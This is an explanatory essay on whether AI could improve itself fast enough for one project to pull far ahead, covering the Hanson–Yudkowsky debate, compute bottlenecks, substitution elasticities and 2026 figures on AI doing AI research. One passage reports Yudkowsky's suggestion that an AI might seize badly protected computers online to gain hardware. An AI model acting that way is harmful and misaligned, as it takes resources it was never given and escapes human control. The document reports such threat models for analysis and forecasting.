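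The closest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents like those of the later web. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone what computers would be good for, and his team used its own tools to develop new ones. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had visited the future and seen modern software. Good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

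IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* applies the same idea to the whole economy. Most small improvements come from people who build and use a thing, not from research laboratories, so things tend to improve more when more people use them. A secret project would miss out on the improvements that come from wide use.

Hanson thinks AI works the same way. In a later post that Tomasik quotes, he says he never saw one reasonable overall design for an AI system do hugely better than another, and that getting many details right mattered much more. He argues that to be much better at learning in general, a project would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small team. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technologies, adds that growing knowledge forces people to specialise, so a group that wants to lead in every area has to hire many specialists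 and can't stay small.

Yudkowsky answers the Engelbart example by arguing that some feedback loops are much tighter than others. He calls this "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Better software made Engelbart's engineers more productive but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that improves its own design also improves the designer. This is a real difference, but the improved AI still has to get the thousands of small insights it needs from somewhere. Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether it could find them alone.

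During the debate, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Several of them apply to AI companies today:

| Condition | Effect on the leader's advantage | AI companies today |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaks out | Smaller | Open models trailed closed ones by about four months in early 2026 |
| Competitors need each other's products | Smaller | Many of them depend on the same few chip makers |
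| Resources are unequal | Larger | A few companies have far more chips than the rest |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Larger | The transformer mattered a lot, but its inventors published it |
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Larger | A good model can help to build the next one |

Hanson puts most weight on leaks. He thinks they are the main reason farming and industry spread among many groups, whereas one early form of life seems to have eliminated all others. Yudkowsky accepted the list but put most weight on winners' growing advantages.

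### Chollet and Vinding: intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, who created the neural network toolkit Keras, went further than Hanson in a 2017 essay on the "impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argues that a brain is only one part of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and their culture, and that most human intelligence is in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago never learned to read and had few hard problems to practise on. Chollet therefore thinks that improving only the brain would do little to increase intelligence, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does little to increase a factory's output.

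Chollet also points out that no single person, out of the billions who have lived, has designed an intelligence greater than their own. He expects civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI, and he thinks no such AI will be able to build a better one by itself either.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding similarly questions, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, whether machines taking over the design of machines would be such a radical shift. Machines already do much of that work, and he thinks the whole economy, more than any individual mind, builds better computers. On this view, replacing the remaining human designers would be one more step in a long process.

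Commenters on Overcoming Bias, the blog that hosted the 2008 debate, likewise objected that human culture and the computer industry have been improving themselves for a long time. Yudkowsky grants that such feedback loops are common but thinks their speeds matter. He notes that a nuclear explosion is also a feedback loop, and a much faster one than most.

Francois Chollet argues that intelligence comes from culture, citing children who grow up without human company and never fully learn to speak or think like other people. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky compares their case with sight, which does not develop properly in an animal raised in the dark. Light was always present as animals evolved, so there was no selection for sight that could develop without it. Likewise, we can learn little from children's need for company about how much information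 company provides, or whether an engineer could supply that information some other way.

He most often replies by asking why Chollet's arguments do not also prove that humans cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also have bodies, an environment and companions, yet changes to the brain still made an enormous difference. Vinding disputes the comparison in *Chimps, Humans, and AI: A Deceptive Analogy*. He argues that our ancestors surpassed other apes when they gained language and began to accumulate culture, and that this step cannot be repeated. He may well be right about where human power comes from, but an AI could start with the accumulated culture and would not need to repeat the step.

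Yudkowsky also uses Go to argue that a single system can overtake a civilisation. People studied the game for centuries, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* replies that Go is simple enough for a small network to play well. AI research is much more complex, and practising it takes far more resources. The Go example shows that a single system can sometimes beat a civilisation, but it provides little evidence about whether one could do so at building AI.

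Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov defeated thousands of people, who coordinated online with four strong players to guide them. He concludes that many human brains combine badly because they can exchange so little information. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* gives a similar example. When 1.2 million people tried to play one game of *Pokémon*, they took 394 hours to finish it, while a child can finish it in about 25. In both examples, the crowd had to agree on one move at a time. Scientists mostly work on different problems and share the results, which suits a crowd much better. Kasparov had benefited from this kind of sharing too, since he had learned from generations of other people's games.

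### What would an AI have to replace?

The sceptics' claim that an AI would have to replace civilisation's work is ambiguous, because civilisation supplies both stocks and flows. The claim is false for stocks, which include most past work. An AI can read existing papers, run existing software and use installed chips from its first day, without repeating the work that produced them.

This is close to Yudkowsky's position. He asks why a superhuman AI could not "eat the Internet", and notes that the original AlphaGo got centuries of human play from stored records, without having to meet the players. In the 2008 debate he suggested that an AI might take over badly protected computers online and then defend them against other AIs, which would give it hardware that other people had built.

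Crivello concludes from examples of individual genius that individuals matter more than Chollet thinks, but these examples also fit the distinction. Albert Einstein worked out special relativity in 1905 while he was a clerk in a Swiss patent office. Isaac Newton developed much of calculus and started on his theory of gravity in the countryside while avoiding the plague. Both men had an excellent stock of knowledge from a university education and the published science of their time, and they got far with little help from colleagues. But Newton took about twenty more years to publish his full theory, and by then he was using newer measurements of the Earth and other astronomers' comet observations.

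A better version of the sceptical argument would leave the past out of it:

1. To leave the rest of the world behind, an AI project needs some inputs that must keep growing.
2. The rest of the world now supplies those inputs.
3. No single project could produce them itself, or buy them, quickly enough to pull far ahead.

Dependence on hardware is much harder to dismiss as an obstacle. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* points out that new chips, for example, take months or years to arrive, so a project that suddenly wanted a thousand times more of them could not get them in a week. Renting would not help much either, because a project that had trained a leading model would already be using a large share of the best hardware.

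Yudkowsky concedes some of this. He imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can only run experiments on ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might then be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for their experiments. At that speed, a year of progress would take about a week. If the computers were 1,000 times faster and the researchers stayed the same, he thinks progress would be at most five times faster. These are guesses, but they show that he expects flows to slow an AI down, though not enough to prevent a fast takeoff.

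He is more radical about physical supplies. He suggests that an AI that could design a protein to fold into any shape might build its own molecular machinery, and would then no longer need most of what the economy produces. Since he wrote that, AI has become quite good at designing proteins, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to work on computational protein design. The designers still order their materials from suppliers and test their proteins in laboratories. Many of the designs fail, and nobody has used them to build a self-sufficient factory. A much more capable AI might, but the ability to design proteins has clearly not been enough by itself.

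### Bostrom's reader

Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI might very suddenly become able to learn from existing human writing. Once it could read well enough, it could absorb the whole internet, including everything earlier versions could not understand. If so, a small improvement in reading might produce an enormous jump in ability.

Tomasik gives two answers. First, he argues that reading ability should improve gradually, because reading as well as a ten-year-old already takes something close to general intelligence. Before an AI could read like a ten-year-old, there would be one that could read like a six-year-old. The owners of that earlier AI would already have let it read the internet, since even modest gains are worth money. When Tomasik wrote, a program called TextRunner was already extracting simple facts from web pages. Second, he argues that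 humanity as a whole has already read most of the internet, because humans wrote it, so an AI would not become more capable than humanity just by reading it too.

Bostrom was right that reading would come by degrees. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could write a few convincing paragraphs but soon became incoherent. GPT-3 could follow a pattern from a few examples, and GPT-4 passed many professional exams. Each had trained on more text than the one before. But Bostrom had the order of events wrong, at least for this kind of AI. Language models learn to read by absorbing the library, rather than before they absorb it, so there was never a moment when an already competent reader first gained access to the internet.

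The claim that humanity has already read everything is weaker, because no one person has, and connections between papers can go unnoticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which causes painfully cold fingers, had abnormalities in the same properties of the blood. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support.

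A model trained on everything written might find many more such connections. A person reading three hours a day would need about 1.6 million years to read the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3. But models trained on very broad collections of text were available for years without producing many well-known discoveries of Swanson's kind. Access to existing knowledge was evidently not enough, and the models also needed to get better at identifying what was worth following up.

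### What else language models have shown

Language models are evidence against parts of Hanson's case. A single model trained with one method can now translate, write programs and answer questions about law and medicine, so a project doesn't need a different kind of learning for each task. Architecture can also matter more than he thought, since at large scale the transformer seems to need far less computation than the LSTM it replaced.

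Other parts of his case look strong. Developers still pay specialists to write exercises in one subject after another, which is like improving hundreds of specific kinds of learning one at a time. They still rely on users to notice faults and on methods that other groups publish.

The evidence on Chollet's argument is also mixed. Nearly all the knowledge in language models comes from civilisation, as he would expect. But this also means that much of the intelligence he places outside the brain can be stored in a file. A company can copy that file in hours, while a child needs years to acquire a much smaller part of that intelligence.

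*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that every year without a sudden takeoff is further evidence against one, because researchers search more of the possible designs and find only smooth progress. That seems right, but the evidence is fairly weak. Yudkowsky's scenario starts when an AI becomes good enough to take over AI research, and until then both he and his critics would expect people to do much of the work. Most sceptics predicted a smooth approach to that point, and Yudkowsky's scenario is only somewhat less compatible with it.

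### Byrnes: a sudden lead without self-improvement

Steven Byrnes expects one project to pull ahead even if its AI never improves itself. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects the right kind of AI to learn new jobs without anyone adapting it to them, as a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours without a research project to prepare them. He says economists instead expect people to adapt AI to each job, while researchers who think language models will become AGI expect other AIs to do it.

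If he is right, the project would need very few ongoing inputs from the rest of the world. Existing chips would be enough, and the last stretch to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

His critics can reasonably doubt that the method could work with so little compute. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that evolution tried out brain designs for hundreds of millions of years, and that AI researchers have reached much the same solutions. It estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 to 5,000 times as much as Byrnes expects. Both estimates rest on uncertain ideas about how much computing the brain does.

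Cheap training also makes a lead harder to keep. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI once they knew how, and that researchers will publish much of the work leading up to it. If the remaining research takes 30 person-years, a team of ten would need three years, long enough for others to catch up. If it takes only a few person-months, the first team could finish before anyone noticed. His case for a takeoff by one project is therefore much stronger at the low end of his range.

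### Fast is not the same as local

Shared inputs are a better argument against one project getting far ahead than against fast progress by everyone. If all the leading companies buy from the same chip makers and read the same papers, none of them can easily outpace the others, but they could all advance very quickly. An example from Hall illustrates this, though he doesn't use it to make this point. He calculates that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same money would buy hardware that runs it 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks. At that speed it could take a college course in ten minutes, but rivals could buy the same hardware and run their own AIs just as fast.

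Writers define "fast" and "slow" takeoffs differently. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives his definitions, in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has debated takeoff with Yudkowsky for years, uses "slow" for something much quicker. The French AI safety centre CeSIA quotes his comparison of a slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution that is "10x-100x faster". The Industrial Revolution took about 80 years in Britain, so Christiano's version would take between about ten months and eight years. That is moderate by Bostrom's definitions, though most people would call it extremely fast.

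A takeoff like that could be very disruptive even with no single project in the lead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have to make major decisions much faster than its institutions were designed to. But the politics would differ from those of a sudden takeoff, which would come with little warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the outcome of a gradual takeoff depends on competition among many companies and governments, so there are many chances to influence it but nobody is really in control.

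Tomasik counts speed and ease of copying in favour of a fast takeoff, but he thinks they are poor reasons to expect one winner, because any rich and technically skilled group near the front could use them. He also expects AI that is almost as good as people to be in wide use before AGI arrives, which would help other groups keep up.

But fast progress can also make a small lead more valuable. Suppose that one laboratory is four months ahead of its rivals, and that better methods make training 2.8 times as efficient each year. Its lead is then worth

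2.8^(4/12) ≈ 1.4 times as much computing

Now suppose that AI speeds up research tenfold everywhere, but rivals still take four months to copy each new method. The leader is then ahead by what used to be 40 months of progress, which is worth

2.8^(40/12) ≈ 31 times as much computing

If the rivals' own AIs also help them copy methods ten times faster, the delay shrinks to about 12 days and the advantage stays at 1.4. So if research speeds up much more than copying does, one project could pull far ahead even though everyone shares the same inputs. Good secrecy would make this more likely. Rivals would also need enough chips to use the methods they copied, and faster thinking would do much less to shorten the wait for chips.

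## Which outside inputs would limit AI that improves itself?

An AI that took over AI research would still need computing time for experiments, new chips, electricity, and measurements of the world outside its computers, none of which it could get just by thinking. Experiments would probably hold it back first, because AI research is largely trial and error and every trial uses chips.

### Four flows and how fast they grow

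AI companies already use most of their research computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training runs of its public models. The rest went into training that never became part of a public product, such as tests of new methods.

The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, which is fast by the standards of most industries. Even at that rate, a project that needed ten times its present computing would have to wait nearly two years, unless it took a larger share of the world's chips. AI might design better chips much sooner, but factories would still have to make them.

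The chips also need power. A million Nvidia B200 chips draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, before counting cooling. Power stations and grid connections take years to build. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Money can relieve some of these shortages. A more capable AI earns its company more money, which the company can spend on chips to train an even better one. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than one that relies only on better methods. They also say that AI spending might eventually outgrow what the economy can pay for.

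A shortage of real-world measurements would mostly limit what AI can do in other fields, such as developing medicines. AI research needs few such measurements because its experiments run on computers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

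### Better software on the same chips

New chips and power stations take too long to build to drive a takeoff within months, so people who expect one usually think it would come from better software. In this debate, "software" means everything about an AI except the hardware, including its training methods and data. In the software-only case, AI improves all of this while the number of chips stays fixed. The number would be fixed in a sealed laboratory, and effectively fixed in a connected one whose AI improved too fast for new deliveries to matter.

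Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 10,000 copies of an AI that does research as well as its human staff. The copies find a way to run the same AI with half the computing power. The laboratory can now run 20,000 copies, which look for the next improvement.

For the self-improvement loop to speed up, the extra copies of the AI must get more research done without a matching increase in chips for experiments. They must also find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find.

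### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Economists have a standard formula for how much two inputs produce together. Applied to AI research, it is

R = [a·L^p + (1 − a)·K^p]^(1/p)

R is the research output, or how fast software improves. L is research labour, from people and AI copies together, and K is the computing available for experiments. The number a sets how much weight labour gets. The number p sets how easily labour and computing can replace each other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, s:

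s = 1/(1 − p)

If s is high, researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by thinking harder about the ones they have run. If s is close to zero, every idea needs its own experiment, and extra researchers have to wait for chips.

Let a be 0.5, and let L, K and R all start at 1. Now keep K fixed and add researchers. When s is 0.5, p is −1 and the formula simplifies to

R = 2L/(1 + L)

Multiplying the number of researchers by ten makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and adding more can never make it more than twice as fast. For any s below 1, R can reach at most 2^(s/(1−s)), which is 16 when s is 0.8.

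| Elasticity s | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | None |

At exactly 1, R is the square root of (L × K). There is no ceiling, but a million times as many researchers get only a thousand times as much done. The ceilings that apply below 1 limit how fast software can improve, not how good it can eventually become.

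Epoch AI once argued from a manufacturing estimate that a software-only takeoff would not get far. One study of American factories put the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines at 0.7. Epoch AI granted that nobody had a good estimate for AI research, but said that an elasticity of 0.7 would end the takeoff before software became ten times as efficient.

Tom Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He points out that such estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to machinery varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. And AI researchers can shrink their experiments in a way that factories cannot shrink their machines. If better software halves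 the computing an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that these do not come to need less computing power. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size than it once could. Yet progress in methods has not slowed. This is a good answer, though researchers also had far more total computing power every year, which they would not have in the software-only case.

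He also gives an extreme example, tentatively credited to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With unlimited copies of an AGI, a laboratory could have them do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so thinking can in principle replace computing completely. Richardson's hall of human computers would have worked the same way, which suggests that the idea is impractical.

Davidson thinks s is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, so the ceiling would be at least 32 times today's speed. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

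### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure s for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff, their pay, the price of computing and the amount of computing used for research. If computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily use computing in place of staff should buy a lot more computing per employee.

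Measuring computing as a simple number of operations gave an s of 2.58, which would mean no ceiling. Measuring it as the number of experiments near the size of the largest models gave an s of −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

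The two results differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If they were buying operations, they were shifting towards the input that had become cheaper, as companies do when one input can replace the other. If they were buying large experiments, they were spending more on the input that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace it.

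The data are not enough to determine which measure is right, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know. Their figures for research computing are also weak. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments use nine times as much computing as final training runs, although the two sources may define research differently. An error in the ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but both results could be wrong if it changed over time.

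The choice matters because Whitfill and Wu find a software-only explosion plausible only if s is at least 1. If s is below 1, an explosion would require software to become so much easier to improve as it got better that a fixed number of human researchers would set one off without help from AI. They consider that fairly implausible.

A fixed number of chips could also limit how much good ideas help, since many improvements have their full effect only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which, once methods reach the level that the available training compute can exploit, further improvements have no effect until more chips arrive.

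### Does each improvement pay for the next?

Even if extra copies speed up research, the self-improvement loop can slow down if each improvement takes much more work to find than the one before. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback from AI systems doing research could overcome this.

Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles once. In the simplest version, each doubling of efficiency lets the laboratory run twice as many copies of the AI, which do twice as much research per day. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much research as the last, but only 89 percent as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.4 times as much research as the last and 19 percent longer.

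Small differences in r compound with each doubling. If the first doubling takes three months, the tenth takes about one month when r is 1.2 and more than 14 months when r is 0.8. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes three months.

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli sets his rate of 2.5-fold a year for efficiency against the staff of leading laboratories, which grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms gives

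r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

He compares this with earlier estimates, including one by Ege Erdil and colleagues based on computer chess. Others come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025).

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
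|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Mainly image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |

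Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. A more serious problem with all the estimates is that companies bought more computing while they hired more people. If the extra computing produced some of the gains, adding AI researchers alone will achieve less than these figures suggest.

Ho and Whitfill assume that s is 1 and that computing accounts for about two thirds of research output. Doubling the labour then multiplies research output by 2^(1/3), a 26 percent increase. This cuts the effective returns to about a third of their previous value, which is below 1. Davidson and Houlden also adjust for limited computing, but they adjust for AI becoming smarter too, which raises the returns again.

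Tadepalli adds that more copies of an AI are not enough if there are research tasks they can't do. He says the usual equations imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. In his own model, the tasks left to people slow down all the other work, so AI must keep taking over new tasks as well as becoming cheaper to run.

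He estimates the first of these rates from tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. By his figures, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work left to people. AI took over tasks fast enough in 85 percent of his simulations, and running costs fell fast enough in 56 percent. An explosion followed only in the 49 percent where both happened.

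Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not a probability. The figure depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of improvement rates produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth did. The model also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so the ceilings described earlier could prevent many of the explosions it produces.

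### Thorstad: why should fast growth last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. They need rapid growth to continue while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude, and AI's quick improvement now doesn't show that it will. A well-known 1960 model of world population, based on its accelerating growth until then, implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed down.

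Thorstad also expects good ideas to get harder to find, as they have in most fields. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in capacity every two years only because the industry put far more people and money into research.

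But the chip figures are weak evidence against an explosion. Capacity doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. If growth was steady while productivity fell eighteen-fold, research effort must have risen eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of capacity, so r was about 5. Even though chips became much harder to improve, a process with those returns would accelerate if its own output did the research. Chip progress didn't accelerate this way because humans did the research, and their number could not double every time chip capacity did.

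AI might remove that limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total thinking is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI does a large share of research, it might sustain growth in research inputs for some time, which people alone could never do. But much of the growth in AI's thinking comes from buying more chips, so it would be slower in the software-only case.

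Thorstad's demand for evidence that growth will last is harder to answer. An r measured over a few years is weak evidence of what happens after software has become a million times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden at least partly accept this, since r falls to zero in their model as software approaches its limits.

### How big might a software explosion be?

The simulations start when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The results depend on three numbers. Davidson and Houlden assume that the new AI initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and that r is between 0.4 and 3.6. They also assume that software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits, though they admit this last range is largely guesswork.

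| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | About 60 percent | About 40 percent |
| 10 years or more | About 20 percent | About 10 percent |

Davidson and Houlden say the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They conclude more loosely that progress could easily be three times as fast over a year, might be ten times as fast, and will not be 30 times as fast without a major new approach to AI.

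These results depend heavily on their assumption that s is 1. Because they credit software with half of recent progress, fitting three years of total progress into one would require software to improve six times as fast as it does now. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights, software could improve at most 5 times as fast, so this would be impossible. At 0.8, the ceiling rises to 16 times, which would allow three years of progress in one but not ten, because ten would require software to improve 20 times as fast.

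A small change in s can therefore make the difference between a dramatic takeoff and none. The two estimates of s for AI research are 2.58 and roughly zero.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system with two steps that both use computing. If AI improves only one step, the system still needs all the computing the other step uses. If the two steps use equal amounts at the start, even cutting one step's computing to zero only doubles the system's efficiency.

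Some parts of AI research have obvious limits too. If the programs that do a model's basic arithmetic already use half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as fast on that chip. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that helps to improve a program to a robot that helps to pick apples. They start from the common observation that agents already contribute to leading-edge research but make only the easy improvements. Progress might then come in spurts, as AI quickly finds the easy improvements in one area and leaves the hard ones to people.

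AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming equally good at work that is harder to check automatically.

### What AI did for AI research in 2026

AI companies now use their own models heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its programs in May 2026. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

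These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their research goes. A researcher might spend $600 a day on agents because the agents are very productive, or because they are convenient and the company pays.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the research AI does. Its staff divided the company's model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by working time and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated each. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The company says it has not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

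That is not necessarily a contradiction. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the work would take 74 percent of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do 50 percent of the work, or more if people also had to wait for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures to test whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which turns results on many tests into a single score. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. They assume r is 1, so each further tripling takes three times as much research as the last. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, a seven-point gain must therefore at least triple research productivity, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point.

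For the actual gain, they took the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. By April 2026, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. That gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 percent per point. Since this is below 15 percent, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is probably getting stronger.

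The true gain may be smaller than 9 percent. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and faster staff do not make experiments run faster. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers thought that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be a gain of only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

Other reasonable assumptions would put the loop above the threshold. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points was worth 19 percent. The value of r matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, but if it grows tenfold, as Anson Ho guesses, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent is enough.

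Two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" in METR (2026), a short note on the work. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better methods. It would help to know how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for spending on those systems.
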